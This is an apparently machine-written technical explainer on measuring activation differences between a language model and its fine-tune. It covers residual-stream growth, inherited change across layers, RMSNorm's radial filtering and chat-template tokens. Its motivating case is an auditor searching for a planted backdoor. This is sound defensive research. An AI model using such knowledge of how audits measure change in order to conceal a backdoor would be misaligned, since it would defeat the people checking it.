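# How activation scale, normalization and chat-template tokens distort measured differences between a model and its fine-tune

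## What an activation difference is and how its size is measured

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Developers first train it on a very large corpus (pretraining), then usually train it further on a smaller, more deliberately chosen set of examples (fine-tuning). Fine-tuning may teach the model to hold a conversation. An attacker may also use it to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger.

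Model diffing is the study of what changed between two models, usually a model and its fine-tune. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes an auditor who has the weights of both models but knows neither the trigger nor the hidden behaviour and has no access to the training data. The auditor can compare the weights, the output probabilities or the activations, which are the vectors a model computes internally between input and output. To compare activations, the auditor runs the same text through both models, subtracts one set of vectors from the other and looks for places where the difference is large. Judging what counts as large takes care, because the size of the difference also depends on things unrelated to what the model learned.

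### The residual stream and its normalization layers

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model holds one vector for each token position, with several hundred entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward module, which works on every position separately. Neither module replaces the vector; each computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. For token $t$ after layer $\ell$ it is

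$$h_{\ell,t} = h_{0,t} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(a_{k,t} + m_{k,t}\right),$$

where $h_{0,t}$ is the embedding, the vector with which the token enters the model, and $a_{k,t}$ and $m_{k,t}$ are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward modules in layer $k$.

An activation taken after layer 20 is thus the sum of everything up to that layer. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), a study of how models represent arithmetic, cautions that the vector it measures after a block is the full state that the next block receives, not the contribution of one block. A difference between two models at layer 20 therefore also contains whatever fine-tuning changed in the nineteen layers before it.

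*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains why a change cannot be traced through the model by simple addition. If we add a vector $v$ to the stream at layer $q$, the state at a later layer is not the old state plus $v$, or plus some simple function of $v$, because every module after $q$ receives a changed input and responds to it non-linearly. Attention also draws on the other token positions, whose vectors may have changed too. A layer can therefore produce different outputs in the two models even if fine-tuning did not change its weights.

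Normalization layers rescale a vector to a standard size before a module works on it. Two versions are common. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's $d$ entries and divides by their standard deviation:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma} + b_i,\qquad \mu=\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d}(x_j-\mu)^2}.$$

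The model learns the gains $g_i$ and the biases $b_i$ during training. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that the subtraction of the mean contributes little, and dropped it:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)},\qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x)=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2}.$$

LayerNorm and RMSNorm rescale $x$ identically when its entries have mean zero. In Zhang and Sennrich's experiments, RMSNorm performed about as well as LayerNorm and cut running time by 7 to 64 per cent, depending on the model. Implementations of both add a small constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.

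Early transformers normalized the residual stream itself, after each addition. According to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (Kan, Li and colleagues, 2025), the standard has since become Pre-LN, which normalizes only the input to each module. The module works on a normalized copy of the stream, and its output is added to the unnormalized stream. A final normalization layer comes before the matrix that turns the last vector into scores for the next token. Some newer models, including OLMo 2, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 according to Kan and colleagues, use Peri-LN, which also normalizes each module's output before adding it. The sum still stays unnormalized. *Peri-LN* (2025) points out that under Pre-LN any large value that a module writes into the stream persists there. Researchers who subtract residual-stream activations therefore subtract unnormalized vectors, while the modules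 downstream work on normalized ones.

### Chat tuning and the chat template

A base model is a model that has only had pretraining. Chat tuning turns it into an assistant by training it on text in a fixed format. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a chat model still just continues a sequence of tokens. A chat template converts a list of messages into the fixed format, usually with special tokens that mark where each message begins and ends and who wrote it.

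In one widespread format, which the Qwen3 models use, an exchange where the user writes "Hi there!" and the model answers "Nice to meet you!" becomes a single sequence, shown here with the template's additions in italics: *turn-opening marker*, *the word "user"*, *line break*, Hi there!, *turn-closing marker*, *line break*, *turn-opening marker*, *the word "assistant"*, *line break*, Nice to meet you!, *turn-closing marker*. The turn markers are special tokens, while the role names and line breaks are ordinary tokens in fixed places. To get a new answer, software ends the sequence with an opening marker and the word "assistant", and the model continues from there. In the Qwen3 example in Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us*, this ending also includes an empty pair of markers for the model's reasoning. Many models also use a special token, the BOS token, at the start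 of every sequence.

In a short exchange, the chat template may well contribute more tokens than the messages do, and its tokens are the same whatever the topic. An average over all token positions weights them the same as message tokens.

Templates also complicate the comparison, because subtracting activations token by token requires both models to process the same sequence. Hugging Face gives the example of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, two chat models that use different markers even though they were fine-tuned from the same base model. Such models perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. A comparison between a chat model and its base model has to use either plain text, which the chat model wasn't tuned on, or a template that the base model wasn't tuned on.

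### The difference and three measures of it

Collecting the data is straightforward. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes a typical procedure: tokenize the input, run it through the original model and store the activations at the chosen layers, run it through the fine-tuned model and do the same, and keep the two sets as pairs. The activation difference at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ is then

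$$\delta_{\ell,t} = h^{\mathrm{ft}}_{\ell,t} - h^{\mathrm{orig}}_{\ell,t},$$

with "ft" for the fine-tuned model and "orig" for the original model, meaning the model as it stood before the fine-tuning in question. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, define δ in the same way, except that they call the earlier model "base" even where, as in most of their experiments, it is already a chat model. The distinction affects the numbers. In one experiment they replaced the chat model by the version that had only had pretraining, so that δ covered the chat tuning as well as the narrow fine-tuning under study, and the difference became substantially larger. The narrow fine-tuning itself was the same in both comparisons.

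The most direct measure of size is the Euclidean length of δ, its raw magnitude:

$$\|\delta_{\ell,t}\| = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\delta_{\ell,t,i}^2}.$$

Its weakness is that it has no fixed unit. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, the average length of the residual stream at corresponding layers was between 4.8 and 20.1 times larger in the models GPT-J and Pythia than in Llama. A raw magnitude of 10 could be a large disturbance in one of these models and a negligible one in another. Within a single model the same problem arises between layers, since activations tend to grow with depth. The relative difference deals with this by dividing by the length of the original activation:

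$$r_{\ell,t} = \frac{\|\delta_{\ell,t}\|}{\|h^{\mathrm{orig}}_{\ell,t}\|}.$$

Some papers report the square of such a ratio. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026), which compares the activations of one model under different prompts, divides the squared size of the change by the squared size of the original activations. A relative difference of 0.1 becomes 0.01 when squared, so values from two papers can be compared directly only if both papers square the ratio or neither does.

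The third measure ignores length altogether. The cosine between the two activations,

$$c_{\ell,t} = \frac{h^{\mathrm{ft}}_{\ell,t}\cdot h^{\mathrm{orig}}_{\ell,t}}{\|h^{\mathrm{ft}}_{\ell,t}\|\,\|h^{\mathrm{orig}}_{\ell,t}\|},$$

equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. A toy case with two entries per vector shows how the measures come apart.

| Original activation | Fine-tuned activation | δ | Raw magnitude | Relative difference | Cosine |
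|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (6, 8) | (3, 4) | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| (3, 4) | (−1, 7) | (−4, 3) | 5 | 1 | 0.71 |
| (30, 40) | (60, 80) | (30, 40) | 50 | 1 | 1 |

The first two rows have the same raw magnitude and the same relative difference, yet in the first the activation merely doubled in length and in the second it turned by 45 degrees. The third row repeats the first at ten times the scale, and only the raw magnitude registers this. The three measures obey a simple identity. If $g$ is the length of the fine-tuned activation divided by the length of the original one, then

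$$r^2 = 1 + g^2 - 2gc,$$

so that the relative difference mixes a change of length with a change of direction, and one cannot recover either from $r$ alone.

When the length stays the same ($g=1$), the identity reduces to $r = 2\sin(\theta/2)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two activations. *Latent Undertow* (2026), a study of how typing errors disturb a model's activations, uses this relation to argue for reporting angles instead of cosines. A rotation of 30 degrees moves the activation about three times as far as a rotation of 10 degrees, but the cosines, 0.866 and 0.985, are much closer together. Even if every cosine between an original model's activations and its fine-tune's is above 0.98, the length of δ may vary several-fold.

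In the same study, a single mistyped letter rotated the activation at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees on average and left its length roughly unchanged. By the formula above, this corresponds to a relative difference of about 0.7 to 0.9. These figures compare two inputs to one model, and fine-tuning may behave differently, but they suggest that a relative difference well above one half does not by itself indicate a dramatic change.

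### Averaging over many inputs

Researchers collect δ over many texts and summarize the differences. They can measure the length of each difference and average the lengths, or average the differences as vectors and measure the length of the result. These two methods can give different results.

Suppose that two inputs give the differences (3, 4) and (−3, −4). Each has length 5, so the average of the lengths is 5. The average of the vectors is (0, 0), and its length is 0. Had both differences been (3, 4), both calculations would have given 5. In general, for $N$ differences,

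$$\left\|\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\delta_i\right\| \;\le\; \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|\delta_i\|,$$

with equality only if all the differences that are not zero point the same way.

The average length of δ measures how far fine-tuning moved the activations on a typical input, regardless of direction, while the length of the average δ measures how far it moved them all in a shared direction. Minder and colleagues were looking for a constant shift of the second kind, so for their Activation Difference Lens (ADL) they averaged δ as a vector over 10,000 samples of unrelated text, separately for each of the first five token positions. If those 10,000 differences had equal lengths and independent random directions, their average would be only about a hundredth as long as a single one, because its length shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of samples. A fine-tune that changes the response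 to every input in a different way could therefore produce a large average length but an average δ close to zero.

The length of the average vector divided by the average length of the individual vectors indicates how much they cancel. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) found a ratio of this kind above 0.97 in every version they trained of their reward models, which are models that score answers, so very little cancelled. However, they measured activations, not differences between models. Activations that share a strong common direction can still change in many different directions under fine-tuning, so the ratio for δ needs its own measurement. The choice between the two quantities also affects normalization. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), which works with differences between contrasting prompts in one model,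 divides the individual lengths once by their own average and once by the length of the average vector. The first method gives a mean of 1 by construction, while the second gives a mean of at least 1, which increases the more the differences cancel.

Relative differences require a similar choice, between averaging them over tokens and pooling the tokens first. Suppose two tokens have original activations of lengths 100 and 1, and both differences have length 1. The relative differences are 0.01 and 1, which average about 0.5. Pooling instead takes the square root of the summed squared differences over the summed squared activations, which gives about 0.014 because the long activation makes up nearly all of the denominator. Large gaps in length also occur in real models, where a few tokens carry entries thousands of times larger than the typical one, known as massive activations.

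### Why an auditor wants a size

A model with 32 layers that processes a thousand prompts of 200 tokens each yields 6.4 million activation differences, each a vector with thousands of entries. Some methods turn such a vector into words or test what it does to the model's output, but an auditor can hardly apply them to every difference. A single number for each layer, token or input would let the auditor rank them and examine the highest-ranked first.

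Researchers often choose the layer in advance. Minder and colleagues read δ at the middle layer because they expected the richest representations there. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* used four layers from the middle of the model onwards, on the grounds that later layers encode more task-specific information. Both choices are reasonable, but neither is based on measurements of the fine-tune being studied, and an auditor who suspects a backdoor has little reason to assume that it is in the layers that earlier studies used. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that Watch the Weights, a method that compares the weights of two models, was tested against a baseline that singles out inputs by the length of the activation difference on each prompt.

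Ranking layers by the size of δ is useful only if that size reflects how much fine-tuning changed each layer. Suppose δ is three times as long at layer 25 as at layer 10. Fine-tuning may have changed layer 25 more, but layer 25 may also have inherited a change from earlier layers, or all activations may be three times as long at that depth. The raw size of δ is the same in all three cases, so an auditor who uses it to choose layer 25 for further work is assuming the first explanation.

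## Why differences look larger in later layers

Even when fine-tuning changed every layer to the same degree, δ is longer in later layers, both because activations grow with depth and because the effects of changes to earlier layers carry forward.

### How fast the residual stream grows

In 2023 two researchers measured the length of the residual stream at every layer of GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, on dozens of prompts. From layer 5 to layer 41, the length grew roughly exponentially, by about 4.5% per layer. They left out the first token, whose length follows a different curve. Many other models also showed exponential growth over long stretches of layers, but in GPT-2 small the length grew faster than exponentially, and in some of EleutherAI's models it fell at some layers.

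Exponential growth is surprising in a model whose modules all receive normalized input. If every module added a vector of the same length, the length of the sum after $\ell$ modules would be proportional to $\sqrt{\ell}$ if the vectors were orthogonal and to $\ell$ if they all pointed the same way. Growth by a constant percentage requires later modules to add longer vectors. With a growth factor of 1.045 per layer, the combined output of a layer's two modules must be at least 4.5 per cent as long as the current stream.

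The researchers traced much of this growth to the weights. In the attention modules, the matrices that transform what a head collects from other tokens grew with depth at roughly the same rate as the modules' outputs. To test the feed-forward modules, the researchers fed each one random vectors of a standard size, so that any growth in the outputs could not come from larger inputs. The outputs still grew at about the expected rate between layers 30 and 43, although they were much larger than the outputs on real text. No single feed-forward weight matrix grew at that rate, but the share of active neurons rose exponentially over part of the depth.

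Their analysis folded the gains of the normalization layers into the neighbouring weight matrices, so part of the growth may come from the gains. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) examined the gains separately in 16 models from nine families and found that they tend to increase with depth. In Llama 2 7B, the average gain before the feed-forward modules rises at almost every layer.

It is less clear why training should produce such weights. The 2023 researchers' best guess was that old content is easier to overshadow than to erase. To erase a vector $v$, a module has to write $-v$ at exactly the right length, but it receives a normalized copy of the stream, which lacks the original length. Writing everything new 4.5 per cent larger at each layer is simpler, and after 20 layers it reduces an old vector's share of the stream by a factor of 2.4. Erasure does seem to happen in some models.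 In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found that many layers in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B write vectors pointing partly against the existing stream, which they interpreted as removing features.

### The curve in newer models

The residual stream still grows strongly in newer models, but few of them follow a single exponential from the first layer to the last. Csordás and colleagues compared the length of each layer's update with the length of the stream in Llama 3.1 70B. The ratio is steady in the first half, drops sharply around the middle and rises again in the last few layers. A layer can't lengthen the stream by more than the length of its update, so the maximum possible growth rate is lower in most of the second half.

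*GEMS* (2026) lists the length layer by layer for one prompt. It rises from 2.09 at layer 0 to 8.38 at layer 8, 12.08 at layer 16 and 39.66 at layer 25. The average growth factor per layer is 1.19 from layer 0 to 8, 1.047 from layer 8 to 16 and 1.14 from layer 16 to 25. The middle rate happens to match GPT-2 XL's almost exactly, but extrapolating from it would underestimate the growth in both the earlier and later layers.

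In other measurements, too, much of the growth in activation length occurs near the end. In *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026), length in Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters rises slowly, then steeply in about the last quarter of the layers. *Self-Improving is Often Sudden* (2026) gives lengths of 47 at the first layer and 371 at the last for a 28-layer vision-language model, with the largest values in the late layers. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that the first and last layers change the length a lot and the middle layers only a little. The total growth also varies between models. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, the average length grew by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J and 8.8 in Llama across the five sampled layers, which did not include the final ones.

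Designs that also normalize each module's output ought to grow more slowly. If every module adds a vector of roughly constant variance $\beta_0$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(h_{\ell+1}) \approx \mathrm{Var}(h_\ell) + \beta_0,$$

so the variance grows linearly and the length only like a square root. The experiments in *Peri-LN* support this. In models with 1.5 billion parameters that normalized only the modules' inputs, the variance grew about linearly with depth before training and exponentially afterwards. With output normalization it stayed far more moderate. Kan and colleagues proved that under Peri-LN the size of the activations grows at most linearly with depth, while Pre-LN has no such limit.

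Srivastava and Kanan, however, found that the variance grew even more with output normalization than without it in their own models, which had 368 million and 1.3 billion parameters. One possible reason is that learned gains rescale each module's output after normalization. Gains that increase with depth can bring the growth back, and the linear bound is of little practical help if the gains are large. Output normalization therefore doesn't guarantee a flat curve, so an auditor has to measure the residual stream of the model at hand.

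### From a longer stream to a longer δ

Suppose that fine-tuning changes the activations at every layer by the same proportion $r$, and that each layer multiplies the length of the stream by $\rho$. Then

$$\|\delta_\ell\| = r\,\|h^{\mathrm{orig}}_\ell\| = r\,\rho^{\ell}\,\|h^{\mathrm{orig}}_0\|, \qquad \frac{\|\delta_m\|}{\|\delta_\ell\|} = \rho^{\,m-\ell}.$$

The proportion $r$ cancels, so the ratio between two layers depends only on how much the stream grew between them. A fine-tune that changed everything by 2 per cent shows the same relative growth across layers as one that changed everything by 20 per cent. With $\rho = 1.045$, the rate for GPT-2 XL, the raw magnitude grows by a factor of 4.9 over the 36 steps for which the researchers reported that rate. It would grow by a factor of 8.3 if the same rate held over all 48 layers.

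The table compares this case with one where fine-tuning makes a single change at the start and every later layer passes it on unaltered. In both cases, the stream starts with a length of 100.

| Layer | Length of stream | δ, constant 2% | δ, one early change | Relative difference, one early change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0% |
| 12 | 170 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.2% |
| 24 | 288 | 5.8 | 2.0 | 0.7% |
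| 36 | 488 | 9.8 | 2.0 | 0.4% |
| 48 | 827 | 16.5 | 2.0 | 0.2% |

In the constant case, a ranking by raw magnitude puts layer 48 first although no layer changed more than another in proportion. When the relative difference does vary, the growth of δ between two layers is the product of two factors, the change in the relative difference and the growth of the stream:

$$\frac{\|\delta_m\|}{\|\delta_\ell\|} = \frac{r_m}{r_\ell}\cdot\frac{\|h^{\mathrm{orig}}_m\|}{\|h^{\mathrm{orig}}_\ell\|}.$$

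If δ is ten times as long at a late layer as at an early one, and the residual stream is five times as long, an auditor still has to explain why the relative difference doubled.

A change of a given length also rotates a longer stream less. A local change of length 2 at layer 48 therefore rotates the activation much less than a change of the same length at layer 5. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) argues that growth in the stream makes it harder for later layers to produce large updates, and finds streams up to 120 times as long in standard models as in counterparts designed to avoid the effect.

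### Inherited change

Even a stream of constant length would usually give a longer δ in later layers, because δ accumulates. Write $F_{\ell+1}(H_\ell)$ for everything that layer $\ell+1$ adds to the stream at a given token, where $H_\ell$ stands for the activations of all tokens after layer $\ell$. Subtracting the original model from the fine-tuned one gives

$$\delta_{\ell+1} = \delta_\ell + F^{\mathrm{ft}}_{\ell+1}(H^{\mathrm{ft}}_\ell) - F^{\mathrm{orig}}_{\ell+1}(H^{\mathrm{orig}}_\ell).$$

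If the two layers add the same vector, the last two terms cancel and $\delta_{\ell+1}$ equals $\delta_\ell$. The earlier change is then measured again at layer $\ell+1$, even though that layer added nothing to it. In a model with 48 layers, a vector that fine-tuning adds at layer 5 is part of $\delta$ at 44 layers, while one added at layer 48 is part of $\delta$ at only one.

How fast δ grows depends on the directions of the differences that the layers add. Suppose that every layer adds a new difference of length 1. If these all point the same way, δ has length $\ell$ after layer $\ell$; if they are at right angles to one another, it has length $\sqrt{\ell}$. In the right-angled case, δ doubles in length between layers 12 and 48. If the stream grows by a factor of 1.045 per layer, the relative difference falls to about 40 per cent of its earlier value over the same span. An auditor who went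 by the length of δ would look at the end of the model, and one who went by the relative difference would look at an earlier layer, even though every layer contributed equally.

Accumulation also makes neighbouring layers look alike. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) showed in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* that a model's accumulated activations remain strongly similar across layers even if each layer adds something unrelated to what the others added. In 15 of the 16 models they tested, the activations were even more similar than this would predict, largely because the layers' additions were correlated. The same geometry applies to δ. If each layer adds a difference of the same size, at right angles to the others, the cosine between $\delta_\ell$ and a later $\delta_m$ is $\sqrt{\ell/m}$, or 0.91 for layers 20 and 24. A large δ in five adjacent layers is therefore weak evidence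 of five separate changes.

A layer also reacts to an altered input, so it may amplify the inherited difference or partly cancel it. In one example, *GEMS* added a steering vector to one model's stream only from layer 9 to layer 20. The altered stream was 3.39 times as long as the unaltered one at layer 20, 1.87 times as long at layer 25, and 1.09 times as long at layer 31. The absolute difference in length also shrank, from about 48 at layer 20 to 34 at layer 25. These figures compare only lengths, so the two streams may still have pointed in quite different directions at layer 31.

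A change may affect later layers more if it occurs early in the model. Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time and measured how much the contributions of all later layers changed. The effects were large when the skipped layer was in the first half of the model and much smaller when it was in the second half, even though the late layers were just as important for the prediction at the current token. Fine-tuning alters a layer less drastically than skipping it does, but if the same pattern holds for fine-tuning, much of the δ at late layers could be a response to changes in the first half of the model.

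### Separating local from inherited change

To isolate what fine-tuning did to one layer, the auditor can run the fine-tuned layer on the original model's activations. Both versions of the layer then receive the same input, so any difference between their outputs comes from the layer's own weights. Adding and subtracting this hybrid output in the equation above splits δ into three parts:

$$\delta_{\ell+1} = \underbrace{\delta_\ell}_{\text{carried over}} + \underbrace{F^{\mathrm{ft}}_{\ell+1}(H^{\mathrm{ft}}_\ell) - F^{\mathrm{ft}}_{\ell+1}(H^{\mathrm{orig}}_\ell)}_{\text{reaction to changed input}} + \underbrace{F^{\mathrm{ft}}_{\ell+1}(H^{\mathrm{orig}}_\ell) - F^{\mathrm{orig}}_{\ell+1}(H^{\mathrm{orig}}_\ell)}_{\text{local change}}.$$

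The auditor runs the original model once and stores its residual stream at every layer, then feeds each fine-tuned layer the stored activations from the layer before it. The activations must cover the whole sequence because attention draws on other tokens. The local change is the fine-tuned layer's contribution minus the original layer's, which is already known from the stored stream. This takes roughly one more pass through the fine-tuned model. If fine-tuning updated only some of the layers, the auditor can check the method by confirming that the local change is zero at all the others.

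For example, suppose the activation is a single number, 10 in the original model and 11 in the fine-tuned one. The original layer adds 0.5 times its input and the fine-tuned layer adds 0.6 times its input, so the results are 15 and 17.6, and δ grows from 1 to 2.6. Of that 2.6, 1 is carried over from the input. Another 1 is the local change, because the fine-tuned layer would add 6 to the original activation, where the original layer adds 5. The remaining 0.6 is the fine-tuned layer's reaction to the changed input.

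The split between local change and reaction depends slightly on which model's activations both layers are run on. Using the fine-tuned model's activations instead would give a local change of 1.1 and a reaction of 0.5. The two versions differ more when the models' activations are far apart, and it is then sensible to report both. The local change also depends on the scale of the layer's output, since the same proportional change in weights produces a larger difference in a module that writes longer vectors. Dividing the local change by the length of what the original layer adds removes this effect but raises the general question of which denominator to use.

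For small changes, the local parts add up to the whole. *Don't Forget the Nonlinearity* (2025) gives the formula for a network without a residual stream, in which each layer's own change passes through the derivatives of all the layers after it. With a residual stream, each later layer contributes an identity matrix $I$ as well as its derivative $J_j$. If $\lambda_k$ is the local change at layer $k$, taken over all tokens, and both models start from the same embeddings, then

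$$\delta_\ell \approx \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\,(I+J_\ell)(I+J_{\ell-1})\cdots(I+J_{k+1})\,\lambda_k.$$

The identity matrices carry a change forward unaltered, and the derivatives describe how later layers respond to it. A large $\delta_\ell$ may come from a large $\lambda_\ell$ or from a small early $\lambda_k$ that many layers amplified.

### Does fine-tuning mostly change the top layers?

Many papers state that fine-tuning mainly affects the layers nearest the output. This view goes back to studies of BERT, an early transformer, and related models. *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (2020) compared pretrained and fine-tuned models using several similarity measures and found that the higher layers were more affected. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) measured the distances between representations in each layer and correlated the distances before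 fine-tuning with those after. Lower layers changed little, while the correlation in higher layers dropped but stayed above 0.5. *Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers* (2025) reports that the cosine similarity between averaged activations starts near 1 and falls most clearly beyond layer 10 of BERT-base's 12 layers.

Growth of the residual stream cannot account for these results. BERT normalizes the stream itself after each addition, and *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) notes that such a stream is bounded in length. Cosines and correlations also do not change when activations are multiplied by a common factor. The results do match what we would expect if each layer inherits differences from the layers before it, since similarity would then start near 1 in the earliest layers and decline as differences accumulate.

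Differences can build up across layers even when fine-tuning changes every layer's weights in the same way. *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* (2021) compared representations before and after fine-tuning in ALBERT, a variant of BERT that uses the same weights at every layer. It used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities among examples in two sets of activations and ignores their overall scale. After fine-tuning, the later layers' representations of the token used for classification looked highly dissimilar to anything in the untuned model. Because the layers share weights, fine-tuning cannot have altered the later layers' weights more than the earlier ones', so the difference must have built up as the input passed repeatedly through the same altered layer.

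BERT's top layers may still have changed more in their own right. *Peri-LN* found that in models that normalize the residual stream itself, as BERT does, gradients shrink as they propagate back to the early layers, which would make those layers' updates smaller. In Pre-LN models, gradients grew as they propagated back at the start of training. Both measurements come from pretraining, so they provide little direct evidence about fine-tuning, but they are a reason not to assume that BERT's pattern holds for current models.

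Studies of Gemma 2 give mixed evidence that differences grow with depth. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared the 9-billion-parameter base model with its instruction-tuned version. The two had similar activations at all depths on web text, but the later layers differed much more on instruction prompts. The weights were the same in both tests, so which layers appeared to have changed depended on the text. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) measured the cosines between representations of 171 emotions and checked how well they agreed before and after tuning. At every model size, the disagreement increased from each third of the model to the next. Growth in activation length cannot explain this, because cosines ignore length, but later layers inheriting changes from earlier ones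 could. However, the mean shift of the activations did not grow steadily with depth.

In the 27-billion-parameter model, disagreement rose from 0.006 at layer 43 to 0.088 at layer 44 and 0.176 at layer 45, so about half of this increase came at the last layer. Last-layer results need particular care. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that, for Qwen2 and Llama models, Hugging Face's software returns the last layer's activations after the final normalization and all earlier ones before any normalization. The last point on a curve drawn from this output therefore measures a different quantity from the other points.

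*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent example for the top layers. In OLMo 2 32B, the distance between the average activations of the base and fine-tuned models stayed below 1 for most of the depth and rose above 12 in the last five layers. This distance is the unnormalized length of the average δ, so both growth and inheritance can raise it. Growth probably contributed, because the largest singular value of the activations, which increases when activations become longer, also rose steeply in roughly the last fifth of the layers in both models. But growth alone would explain the whole increase only if the residual stream grew by a factor of about 1.6 per layer, well above the rates measured in other models.

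Zhao and colleagues regard CKA, which stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and fell to about 0.94 at the end, as confirmation that the distance between average activations grows in later layers. But CKA subtracts the average activation before comparing the models, while the distance between averages measures only what CKA removes. The two metrics therefore measure separate changes that happen to occur at similar depths. The fall in CKA cannot come from a uniform change of scale, but it could come from differences inherited from earlier layers, if the last layers are very sensitive to them.

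Their comparison of weights is better evidence, because differences in one layer's weights do not carry over into the weights of other layers. The attention weights also moved furthest in the top layers. But this is also a raw distance, so if the top layers have larger weights to begin with, as in GPT-2 XL, the same proportional change will look larger there. When Zhao and colleagues restricted fine-tuning to part of the model, training the layers with the largest differences did not give the best results. Updating only middle layers of OLMo 2 7B gave a score of 37.5 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 28 per cent for the standard method applied to all layers. Updating only the top fifth made performance worse.

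## What normalization layers remove from a difference

The raw magnitude and the relative difference both describe the unnormalized residual stream, but attention and feed-forward modules take a normalized copy as input. Two differences of equal length can therefore change a module's input by very different amounts, and one may not change it at all.

### The derivative of RMSNorm

Write $\hat h = h/\|h\|$ for the unit vector along an activation $h$, γ for the vector of learned gains, and ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication. Since $\mathrm{RMS}(h)$ equals $\|h\|/\sqrt d$,

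$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \gamma\odot\sqrt d\,\hat h.$$

The output depends only on the direction of $h$. To find out how it changes when fine-tuning turns $h$ into $h+\delta$, start with the length. Its square is $\|h\|^2 + 2h\cdot\delta + \|\delta\|^2$. If δ is short compared with $h$, the last term is negligible, and taking the root gives

$$\|h+\delta\| \approx \|h\| + \hat h\cdot\delta.$$

So the length changes only by as much of δ as points along $h$. Normalization divides by this length, and for small changes

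$$\frac{1}{\|h+\delta\|} \approx \frac{1}{\|h\|}\left(1-\frac{\hat h\cdot\delta}{\|h\|}\right).$$

Multiplying by $h+\delta$ and dropping the products of two small terms leaves

$$\frac{h+\delta}{\|h+\delta\|} \approx \hat h + \frac{1}{\|h\|}\Big(\delta - (\hat h\cdot\delta)\,\hat h\Big).$$

The vector $(\hat h\cdot\delta)\,\hat h$ is the same as $\hat h\hat h^\top\delta$. Subtracting the original output and restoring $\sqrt d$ and the gains gives the first-order change:

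$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h+\delta)-\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) \approx \gamma\odot\frac{\sqrt d}{\|h\|}\left(I-\hat h\hat h^\top\right)\delta.$$

*Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization* (2025) derives this derivative with the gains included; many papers set them to one.

### Radial and tangential parts

Any δ is the sum of a radial part, $(\hat h\cdot\delta)\,\hat h$, along the original activation, and a tangential part perpendicular to it. The matrix $I-\hat h\hat h^\top$ deletes the radial part and leaves the tangential part unchanged. *A Geometric Analysis of Sign-Magnitude Asymmetry in a ReLU + RMSNorm Block* (2026) calls RMSNorm a "radial filter" for this reason.

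If $h = (30, 40)$, which has length 50, and both gains are 1, the normalized output is (0.849, 1.131). The table shows how two differences of length 5 change this output.

| δ | Fine-tuned activation | Its length | RMSNorm output | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), radial | (33, 44) | 55 | (0.849, 1.131) | 0 |
| (−4, 3), tangential | (26, 43) | 50.2 | (0.732, 1.210) | 0.141 |

Both differences have a raw magnitude of 5 and a relative magnitude of 0.1, but only the tangential one changes the next module's input. The formula gives a change of $\sqrt2\cdot 5/50 = 0.141$, within half a per cent of the exact value.

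The formula also divides the tangential part by the length of $h$. If the original activation were (300, 400), the same tangential difference would change the output by only 0.014. *Chaos in reason* (2026) points out that if an earlier operation has made the activation longer, the next normalization shrinks any perturbation by the same factor. When δ and the stream grow by the same factor with depth, the two effects cancel, so a tangential difference that stays at 2 per cent of the stream changes the normalized input equally at every layer, even if its raw magnitude is eight times larger at the last layer than at the first.

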